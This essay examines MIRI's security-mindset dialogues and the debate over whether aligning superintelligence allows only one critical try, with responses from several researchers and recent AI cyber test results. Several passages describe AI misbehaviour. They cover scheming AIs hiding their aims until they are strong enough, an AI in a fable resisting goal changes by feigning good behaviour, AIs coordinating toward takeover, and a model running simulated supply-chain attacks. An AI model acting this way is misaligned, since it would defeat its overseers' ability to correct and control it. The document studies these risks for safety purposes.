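# Security mindset and the one critical try in MIRI's view of alignment

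## Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogues on security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and AI researcher who in 2000 co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and MIRI are best known for their work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise. They hold that aligning a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, requires the habits of thought used in computer security, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. Their position includes the claims that developers will face a try they cannot repeat and that they can learn little of use before it. A person can accept either claim without the other.

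The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset", though he may not have coined it. Schneier (2008) makes no claim to the phrase in *The Security Mindset*, and abramdemski was unsure of its origin in the LessWrong wiki entry *Security Mindset*. Security people think about how to make a thing fail, whereas engineers think about how to make it work. Schneier's example is a toy ant farm that came without ants. The box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could post some. Schneier's friend was surprised that one could get ants by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down.

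Yudkowsky took up the term in two fictional dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, which MIRI published on consecutive days in November 2017. In both, a security professional named Coral explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist who repeatedly comes close to understanding but doesn't quite.

### Rare faults and deliberate search

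Amber begins by asking why security should be a separate subject, given that programmers already have to stop their programs from crashing. Coral answers that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ triggers a fault. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait for the first misbehaviour is around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so random testing will never find such a fault. But somebody who understands the program can work out what a bad input would have to look like and then write one.

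This arithmetic also answers an objection that people raised to Schneier's idea from the start, that good engineers already think about failure all day. One engineer made it in a comment on *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post about Schneier's essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that, given a few billion events, chance is more devious than any human adversary. He is right about faults that turn up once in a billion events, but the faults in Coral's example are so rare that chance is unlikely to produce one in a few billion.

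Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from facing an opponent who may be cleverer than oneself. Coral calls this almost right but attributes the difficulty to optimization, meaning any systematic process that selects for particular outcomes and so drives a program into states that chance would not reach. A hostile hacker is one example. The hacker's intelligence matters only if the program has bad states, and a strong enough search may find those even if nobody wishes the programmer harm. Yudkowsky's argument for applying security mindset to AI depends on this correction. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral extends the point to pressures that arise inside a system. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal could put that kind of pressure on its own safeguards without any hostile intent.

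### The password file

Yudkowsky divides security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The harder part, deep security, is removing assumptions that a system's safety depends on, so that fewer of them can be wrong. His worked example in MIRI's first dialogue is the file of usernames and passwords that a computer checks at every login.

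An ordinary paranoid imagines someone reading the password file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. This assumes that nobody gets around the protection, and the special code behind it may well have more bugs than the rest because it runs less often. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine, and a thief who can steal the file can perhaps steal the key. Coral asks why Amber should stop there instead of encrypting the key, hiding the key to that key, and continuing until there are seven keys in seven places. Amber feels that this is silly but can't say why.

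If each hiding place had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, and the seven discoveries were independent, a thief would collect all seven keys one time in ten million. But a thief who has already read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, bypassing the file system where the other keys are hidden, and can then get them with almost no extra effort. The chance of losing all seven keys therefore stays close to the chance of losing the first. Adding hiding places may even raise it, because each one needs new code, and the code that hides the fourth key could contain the bug that lets the thief read the disk.

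Coral's own solution is for the computer to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash comes from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user types in a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file still has nothing that the login screen will accept. Amber supposes that this makes the system simpler, but Coral replies that it makes the reasoning about the system simpler, because that reasoning no longer assumes that nobody can read the file. Coral would still stop people from reading the disk, in case the hash function turns out to have a flaw. She would also salt the hashes, mixing a random string into each password before hashing it, to make weak passwords harder to recover in bulk. She treats both measures as backups to the hashing,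 which should be secure without them.

Extra layers are somewhat more valuable than this ranking suggests. In a LessWrong comment on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the reader niconiconi argued that redundancy can itself be deep when its parts are independent. Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method, splits a key into shares for different trustees, so a thief has to obtain most or all of the shares separately. Coral could accept this without changing her argument, since her objection to the seven keys was that a single hole exposes them all.

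Deep security also includes failures that look harmless. Ed Felten's CITP post gives the standard example, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic mail, such as flight delay notices, often gave the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, though they did not own that domain. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking hard about what mail might reach the address. It could also have noticed that it was relying on the mail going nowhere, and stopped relying on that without working out the harm. Felten commented that "the first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you."

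Yudkowsky then steps out of the fiction to apply the rule to AI. He had once discussed how to measure the rate of improvement inside a growing AI system, in case a breakthrough came while it ran overnight, and the other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. Developers should build the system to suspend itself once it has improved by more than a set amount, and to stay suspended until a programmer has checked the progress. Likewise, a system that discovers a new capability should wait for an operator to approve its use. Requiring approval avoids relying on an operator to watch and press a stop button, which works only if the discovery and any damage unfold slowly enough for a human to react.

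This removes one assumption, about speed. The design still assumes that the meter registers the improvements that matter, that the AI does not get around it, and that the operator can tell a safe capability from a dangerous one. Yudkowsky grants that such a system might fail through some other mistake, but he thinks this is a better problem to have than a design that hurts people even when it works as intended. His more demanding advice is never to run a search that would do harm if it succeeded. In his view, developers who rely on such a search finding nothing have built something that is trying to hurt them but lacks the ability.

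### Safety stories without the word "enough"

Amber asks how anyone could train this skill, and Coral suggests an exercise that she says will probably not work. The person writes down the safety story, which is the chain of factual assumptions behind the conclusion that a system is safe, and then asks whether they believe each assumption. The hard part is keeping their wishes out of the wording. Amber begins with the assumption that the login system works to keep out attackers, which is only what she hopes for. Coral offers "nobody can guess the password" as a rough draft, but this is still only a claim that the attacker fails, and she asks Amber why she believes it. Amber tries "too hard to guess", and then a password with "high-enough entropy" (entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a password is, and each bit doubles the number of possibilities). Coral rejects "too hard" and "enough"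 because both words still describe the facts relative to what the speaker wants.

In MIRI's first dialogue, Coral says she was hoping for two flat statements, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total. The second still needs support, so she breaks it down into three claims: the system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

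The figures are about right. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections at one try a second make roughly 8 × 10¹¹ tries, a little under a trillion. Fifty bits allow 2⁵⁰ passwords, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If all of them are equally likely, a trillion tries succeed about 0.1% of the time. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on what the password protects, so people still have to decide what counts as "enough", but they can now see the threshold and argue about it.

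Coral's three supporting statements all concern guesses made through the login page. A LessWrong reader called daozaich, a former security consultant, pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that a thief who steals the file of hashes can guess on his own machines, without the login page's limits. He estimated that passwords below 45 bits are then lost, and that anyone with a password below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. With hardware that computes a billion hashes a second, a thief would try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about thirteen days, though a deliberately slow hash function would make this take much longer. Hashing therefore removes one assumption but makes the system depend more on another, that the passwords are strong. Daozaich would go further than Coral in removing assumptions. He would have the user's browser prove that it knows the password without sending it, so that the server need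 not be trustworthy either.

Yudkowsky wrote the exercise down because he was attempting the same thing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as generally competent as a human. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with statements about which networks a given training process can reach and what properties all of those networks share. In 2017 he did not have a safety story that met this standard. The sample he gives uses letters in place of the properties, and he admits that it still contains too much goal-laden language.

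### Merchant drones and the logistic success curve

Two days later in the fiction, Amber comes back wanting Coral to give a few security tips to Mr. Topaz, the head of a company she has invested in. The company has raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning. Mr. Topaz plans to think about security once there is a working prototype and a small pilot market. When asked whether somebody might trick the drones into handing out money, he says that of course nobody is going to program them to do that.

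Coral is willing to try but sure that she would fail, because a man who answers like that is not using even ordinary paranoia. She also has two reasons to doubt that an adviser's tips could secure any project of this kind. The first is technical. Engineers cannot add security to a finished product, because an attacker can target every part he can reach and everything those parts interact with. The developers have to build all of it robustly and leave out much of what they wanted. Coral estimates that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, does less than a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does, because its developers cannot review more code than that. She expects security to add two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. A better method does not help in a race, because a rival can always use the same method carelessly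 and finish sooner.

Coral's other reason concerns power inside the company. An adviser has limited goodwill and must win an argument each time she wants a convenient feature switched off. For something as hard as a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Investors can't easily supply such people, because those who lack the skill have trouble recognising it in others and tend to hire someone who merely talks soberly about risk.

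Readers raised technical objections in the LessWrong comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines, so that its safety depends mostly on the comparatively small amount of software that keeps them apart. This seems to refute the claim that developers must build everything robustly. Another reader answered that the designers of Qubes had put security above speed and convenience before they wrote any code, as Coral says a project must. Someone else proposed releasing a sandboxed version of the drones and paying people to break it, which would at least expose the system to a real optimizer before launch. Someone replied that firms with bounty schemes often refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge considers unimportant, and Mr. Topaz sounds like such a person.

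Amber also argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral replies that effort does not add percentage points. It multiplies odds, the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. If the odds are *o*, the probability is *o*/(1 + *o*), and a plot of that probability against the logarithm of the odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. She puts Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 against. Good advice, tactfully delivered, might make his odds five times better, which brings them to 200,000 to 1 against. The same improvement does very different things at different starting points:

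| Chance before | Odds (success : failure) | Odds, five times better | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 : 1,000,000 | 1 : 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 5 : 99 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 15 : 85 | 75 : 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 5 : 1 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 : 1 | 95 : 1 | 99% |

Mr. Topaz's odds of success would have to be about 110,000 times better to reach the 10% chance that Amber hopes for. Coral advises giving up on projects like his and spending the effort on ones that already have something like a 15% chance.

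The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it doesn't determine where on the curve a given project stands, and nearly all of the disagreement is about that. Coral makes her prediction about Mr. Topaz without having met him. A LessWrong reader raised a good objection, asking whether she could make a million predictions of this kind and be wrong only once, and added that doubt about one's own model is a large part of security mindset. Using the same curve, someone who puts an AI project's initial chance of success at one in a million will regard modest safety work as worthless, while someone who puts it at 15% will regard the same work as the best use of anyone's time.

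### Whether the skill is innate

The most persistent complaint about the dialogues concerned talent. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, replied to Yudkowsky that the essay treats security mindset as something people either have or lack, which could discourage them from working at it. Exam scores in his class had formed a single hump, whereas he would expect two if the ability were all-or-nothing. He guessed that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum, and said he had become dramatically better at finding bugs by reading code slowly before running it. He also argued that software is insecure because most organisations don't practise even ordinary paranoia, since nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack. At one firm he worked for, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe one, and nobody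 had run the code search that would have found the mistake.

One class's exam scores are weak evidence, particularly since an exam may test knowledge and not the skill in dispute. Yudkowsky's evidence is no stronger. He relies on Schneier's remark that a security mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, but Schneier offered it as speculation and went straight on to praise a University of Washington course that was trying to teach one. Colleges are still trying. *Practicing your security mindset*, a Carleton College assignment, has students post security observations about the world around them. Yudkowsky also cites the many websites that require capitals and digits, and so accept "Password1!" while rejecting the far stronger "correct horse battery staple". Coral infers that nobody near the top of those companies had both the knowledge and the standing to object. Maxwell's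 explanation is that counting character types is much easier than measuring entropy, and that programmers have deadlines. One would expect to see the rule under either explanation.

There is little research on the question. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having it, and found three connected habits that develop in different ways: watching for anomalies, investigating them, and judging how much the resulting flaws matter. Because there was no comparison group, the interviews cannot show whether other people could acquire these habits. All three habits concern finding and weighing flaws, which is closer to what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia than to redesigning a system so that it no longer depends on an assumption.

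Coral's position is milder than its critics made it out to be. She says in MIRI's first dialogue that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", and she urges underconfident readers to try. For the easier half, she recommends exercises such as an exam that asks for the first hundred digits of pi, which students can pass only by finding a way to cheat. When Amber suggests that the halves differ in degree, Coral doesn't much mind what anyone calls the difference. But she also suspects that many people will never manage the harder half, and she says, with no evidence beyond her experience, that those without security mindset always fail on systems of any complexity.

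Her advice about Mr. Topaz holds even if the skill isn't innate, as long as it is scarce, slow to acquire and hard for outsiders to recognise. A story from the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* fits this well. A medical-equipment company made one of its development managers head of security, paid for training and hacker conferences, and after some years had a man who could judge consultants and hire real experts. At another company that tried the same thing, the security staff grew tired of having no influence and quit. So a firm can learn this skill if it has years to do so and gives its security staff authority.

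A reader of the second dialogue pointed out that PayPal did not know at the beginning that fraud would be its problem, and that it succeeded largely because it became so good at fighting it. The company seems to have had years to learn. Its example contradicts Coral's claim that security must be there from the start, if that claim is taken as a general rule. But Coral allows exceptions, and thinks it sensible to fix faults as they show up if a product handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't injure anyone. Even for the drones, she asks whether the company could repay every customer after the worst possible day, and whether paper receipts would reveal a problem within twenty-four hours. Amber says no to both. PayPal could see its losses from fraud, survive them and change its methods before the next ones, whereas MIRI expects that after the first serious failure of a misaligned superintelligence,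 nobody will be able to change anything.

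## Why alignment is said to get only one critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument behind this expectation in June 2022, in a long list of reasons for pessimism called *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Item 3 of the list, which MIRI hosts on its website, concerns the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI runs that could kill or disempower everyone if it were misaligned. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

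1. Sooner or later somebody will run an AI capable enough to kill everyone.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will survive to try again.
3. Developers can learn all sorts of things from weaker AIs, because they survive their mistakes with those, but they cannot learn from a fatal mistake with a stronger one.
4. So their methods have to work the first time anyone relies on them with an AI of the dangerous kind.

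The dangerous AI doesn't have to start out as a superintelligence. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on computers it hacks. He doesn't ask for perfect alignment either, and would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak, safe systems, because others will catch up and build a strong one that could destroy the world, and the weak systems can't stop them.

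Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. He thinks that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. To use invented numbers, an approach with a 5% chance of working on each independent try has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of working at least once in fifty tries, compared with 5% in a single try. Real retries would help even more, because people would change the approach after each failure.

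The result depends as much on the 5% as on the number of tries. If research on weaker AIs could raise the chance of success to 90% beforehand, losing the other forty-nine tries would matter much less, though a 10% chance of extinction is still enormous. Yudkowsky gives his reasons for thinking the chance is low in later items of the list, not in item 3. One is that nobody can train a dangerous AI by letting it try to kill people and correcting it when it does, so whatever makes it safe has to come from training under safe conditions and carry over to conditions in which the AI has options it never had before.

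Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only then. For example, an AI can't act on a real chance to get rid of its programmers until it has one. Another late problem might be an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He suggests that someone who knew nothing about the order in which problems arise might guess, as a placeholder, that this deception begins about halfway through. Half the problems of superintelligence would then first appear after AIs had begun to deceive. He agrees that researchers could ​produce late problems early in a laboratory and that this would help, but they would have to foresee every lethal problem and find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

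Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the period when a misaligned AI could not yet kill everyone "Before" and the period when it could "After", and they regard the gap between the two as the central difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Alignment methods have to work After, but all the experiments that people are sure to survive happen Before.

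### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who had run the alignment team at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky's list in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try, which he thought was false. He expected researchers to get a lot of feedback about what works, making the process closer to ordinary research and development.

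Four years later, Yudkowsky (2026) rejected this reading of his view in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He says that earlier experience helps, and that people would fail sooner and worse without it, but he doubts that it will be enough. He argues by analogy that lending a man ten dollars can't show whether he would be honest with a billion, because a thief can also see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. An AI under test may likewise work out that it couldn't win yet.

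Readers disagreed about whether Christiano had misread Yudkowsky. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader compared the dispute to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and someone objecting that she underrates how sales bring in money. Another reread the 2022 list, found it extremely negative about what people can learn from safe systems, and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated mildly.

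Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had made a complaint like Christiano's, restated his position in reply. He accepts that there will be critical tries, and thinks that each level of AI capability brings some probability of a catastrophe that people can't undo. But he expects work with weaker AIs to lower that probability substantially. Researchers can study alignment on them, use them to strengthen the world's defences, and get them to do some of the research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky keeps pointing out ways such preparation can fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to work.

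Yudkowsky shows that a project can allow plenty of testing and still get only one critical try, but his historical comparisons can't establish how much of what people learn from today's models will carry over to a superintelligence. Marks doesn't quantify this either.

### Which tries are critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that acting on an assumption is a critical try for that assumption if being wrong would be disastrous. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water, for example, is assuming it isn't poisoned, and won't be able to learn from the mistake if it is. People drink anyway because the water is almost certainly fine. So the fact that a failure would be final isn't a reason for alarm unless there is some reason to think the failure is likely.

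Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They generally do it by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one to learn from. He thinks the central worry about AI is that no such settings exist, and insists that this is separate from the claim that there is a critical try.

To say when the critical try comes, he uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of an AI, or a group of AIs, to take over the world if it tried. Once AIs have it, human survival depends on what they choose to do, and no longer on what they are unable to do. People may not notice when this happens. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms:

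| Who could take over | What a takeover would require | Prospects for preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Achievable if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth aiming for |
| Several AIs together | All of them try, and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some of these AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs separately, within a short time | All of them seek power at around the same time | Harder still, because cutting off communication doesn't prevent it |
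| Several AIs separately, over a long time | All of them seek power, and people fail to correct it | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with each case as it comes |

Even if no single AI can take over, many acting together might. For example, if people can restrain a very capable AI only with the help of three others, all four together might be able to overpower everyone else. People could make it harder for AIs to coordinate by denying them private channels or relying more on tools that aren't agents. Carlsmith thinks research on preventing coordination is neglected and may work for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. If development continues unabated, though, he expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over. Even AIs that never communicate might all try to take over at the same time if a war broke out or one of them visibly made an attempt.

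Yudkowsky is harsher about the hope that AIs will police one another. He thinks that superintelligences able to bargain would divide the gains among themselves and have no reason to spare the Earth. He also says that a plan to balance AIs against each other would itself have to work the first time, which is true even for someone who thinks the plan is likely to succeed.

The danger does not end with one success, since developers may go on to build more powerful AIs. If ten successive systems could each take over, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%. A reader of Yudkowsky's post worked out that if the series never ends, a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run even if the risk from the *n*th system shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, because the risks add up without limit. Marks expects the series to end, either in a catastrophe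 or when people hand over to AIs that will deal with the problem properly.

### Gradual progress

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the division into Before and After is far too sharp. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he argues that AI capabilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and that AI passes the human level in different skills at different times. He adds that the people defending against AI also get better AI to use. He pictures a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, in which developers only ever have to apply what they learned from earlier problems to the next model. He expects accidents of growing size long before an AI can kill everyone. People would then have many tries, although he grants that they might all fail.

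Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures that developers can observe and learn from, and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if AI crosses that gap smoothly, developers still have to generalise from one side to the other.

Clara Collier had made a similar case to Barak's in her review of the book for *Asterisk Magazine*, writing that continuous progress implies "more than one shot at the goal". In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, who works at MIRI, compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for a second attempt. Everything people know about spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still get only one shot. Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would be good for alignment research. He says it would give people practice at related and probably easier problems, but not experience with an AI that can take over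 the world. He adds that continuous progress may still be fast, and that the book's scenario doesn't depend on an AI rapidly improving itself.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out a weakness in the asteroid comparison. An asteroid sets a deadline, and earlier warning would allow time for a second interception. A shield close to the Earth would be a better comparison, because nobody could see how well it worked before the asteroid hit it.

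Yudkowsky and Harms are right that gradual progress doesn't remove the step from survivable failures to fatal ones. Barak nearly grants this, since he thinks AIs built deeply into the world's infrastructure could do extinction-level damage if they all turned malicious at once. But the step may be small or large, and lessons from survivable failures are more likely to carry over if it is small. How quickly people can respond also matters. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940, in which battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between the first and the next.

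Christiano, long a leading defender of the gradual view, may have become less sure of it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow transition, as he defines it, at 40%.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a result that looks like a jump in capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor GPT-6 Astra broke in on all eleven runs that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on all twelve. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's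 twelfth run. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit their use for hacking, nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted.

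A test that counts only complete success can make steady improvement look sudden. Taking over an earlier, easier AISI network required 32 steps. A model that completes each step independently with probability 0.9 gets through all 32 about 3% of the time, and at 0.99 it does so 72% of the time. AISI's results on that network are consistent with this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in three of ten attempts but completed 22 steps on average. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 separate challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement in one generation, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges and the newer one still failed most of them.

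Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

Barak can therefore say that the underlying ability grew continuously, if fast, and that AISI discovered it in a simulation, using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. But the owner of a network cares whether an intruder gets all the way in, and within one generation the models went from never managing this to always managing it. Taking over the world would presumably also need many steps to go right, so AIs might go from incapable of it to capable with little warning. AISI told the models to break in, so the test can't show whether a model would attempt anything of the kind unasked.

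### Whether misaligned AIs would show themselves early

Barak finds it very unlikely that AIs with hidden aims would go undetected. They would have to conceal their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. A model too weak to take over would also have to care enough about its successors to wait for one of them to do it. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation to the next, so people would notice it in the laboratory or, if not there, once the models are in use.

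Some failures are visible. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Developers also seem able to reduce some of these failures. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions.

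All of this is evidence about AIs that get caught. A commenter on Barak's post described a case in which such evidence would mislead. Suppose scheming AIs can hide reliably above some level of capability, but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers can then study only the schemers too weak to hide, but their methods have to work up to the level where takeover is possible. The weak schemers may also be a poor guide to the strong ones, because they are bad at hiding.

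An AI might still have reason to act early. If it expects a stronger model with different aims to replace it soon, it gains little by waiting, and another commenter noted that it might then attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success. A failed attempt would warn everyone. AIs that were perfectly allied with their successors would not have this reason to act early.

As a reader of Yudkowsky's post observed, alignment allows only one try if failures tend to produce AIs that scheme for power. If failures mostly produce AIs that cheat on their tasks or behave erratically, people will usually survive and can fix what went wrong. Good behaviour in current models doesn't show which kind of failure to expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but still called the problem unsolved.

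Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One of them answered that models should first get close to zero failures on the safety tests they already face, without lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases. He said this would not overturn his general view but would shift his expectations substantially. He thinks developers are falling short on today's easier problems, and he doesn't see why he should trust the same methods with much harder ones.

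## What spacecraft, ciphers and steam engines show

People debating whether alignment methods will carry over to stronger AIs often compare alignment to other kinds of engineering. Yudkowsky made three such comparisons in his 2016 Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem*. He said alignment is hard like rocketry because running an algorithm at a superhuman level puts it under stress, and things break that didn't break before. It is also hard like building space probes, he said, because the system may be out of reach when something goes wrong, and somewhat like cryptography, because a powerful search may find any flaw. These difficulties can occur separately. Engineers can replace a rocket engine that blows up under the enormous stress of a test, whereas nobody can go and repair a probe coasting towards Mars, though it is under very little stress.

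MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of the talk, illustrates stress with a fable about an AI that programmers build to produce smiles. At first it can only find one way to do this, which is to make the people around it happy. After an upgrade, it thinks of giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they saw this coming, so it behaves reassuringly until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky compares testing such an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. The draws give good statistics only about that barrel, and he thinks a smarter AI is a different barrel.

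In the fable, the programmers write the goal as a formula and then patch it, which is not how developers make today's language models. The worry about the second barrel doesn't depend on that detail, but its seriousness depends on how different the barrels are, which can't be determined from the fable.

### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

In 2018 MIRI published another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people have aircraft but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's physics. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso supposes the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and adjust on the way. Beth's institute is working on how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no air. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to launch a spacecraft from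 a cannon. Beth knows that, but thinks anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

Newton's physics gives the answer in a short calculation. A ball moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*. Gravity supplies an acceleration *g*, so the ball stays in orbit if *v* = √(*gR*), which is about 7.9 kilometres a second near the Earth's surface. People in Beth's world can't write down the first step, because they have no mathematics for getting from changing accelerations to positions.

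MIRI had already used the comparison in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which places the understanding of AI alignment at the "what is calculus?" stage. It also proposes a benchmark, which is whether someone with an extremely powerful computer, internet access, an automated factory and a great deal of money could program the computer to reliably do something simple, such as make as much diamond as possible. MIRI thought anyone who could do this would have finished a large share of alignment research.

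A defender of the dialogue conceded in the comments that it only describes where Yudkowsky thinks the field stands, and gives no argument that he is right. It also leaves out the single critical try. Engineers in Beth's world could launch a rocket, watch it miss and start asking why, and MIRI grants that a civilisation might reach space by trial and error without calculus. Real aviation began much like this. The Wright brothers copied the way birds twist their wings to steer, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel without much formal theory. Missing concepts slow such engineers down, but are deadly only if nobody can try again after the first serious failure.

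Yudkowsky now denies that he ever expected anyone to get superintelligence right by pure theory. In 2026 he claimed that engineers succeed at unforgiving projects by starting from a design that should work according to well-understood science, then spending years on everything that might stop it from working. If somebody asked aerospace engineers to use the same careful methods to make a contagious virus that cures ageing, they would refuse, because no science describes what the finished virus would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than what goes on inside a language model.

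### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

Space probes start from well-understood science, and some still fail. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. It should have passed about 226 km above the surface, skimming the atmosphere. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) says it came in more than 170 km too low, and that heat and drag presumably destroyed it. *Mars Climate Orbiter*, an encyclopedia entry on the mission, gives its closest approach as 57 km.

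The fault was in a program on the ground. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed, and from time to time it fired small thrusters to slow the wheels down. Each firing also nudged it off course, so the navigators needed to know how big each push was. The specification required this figure in newton-seconds, but as NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains, the program supplied it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

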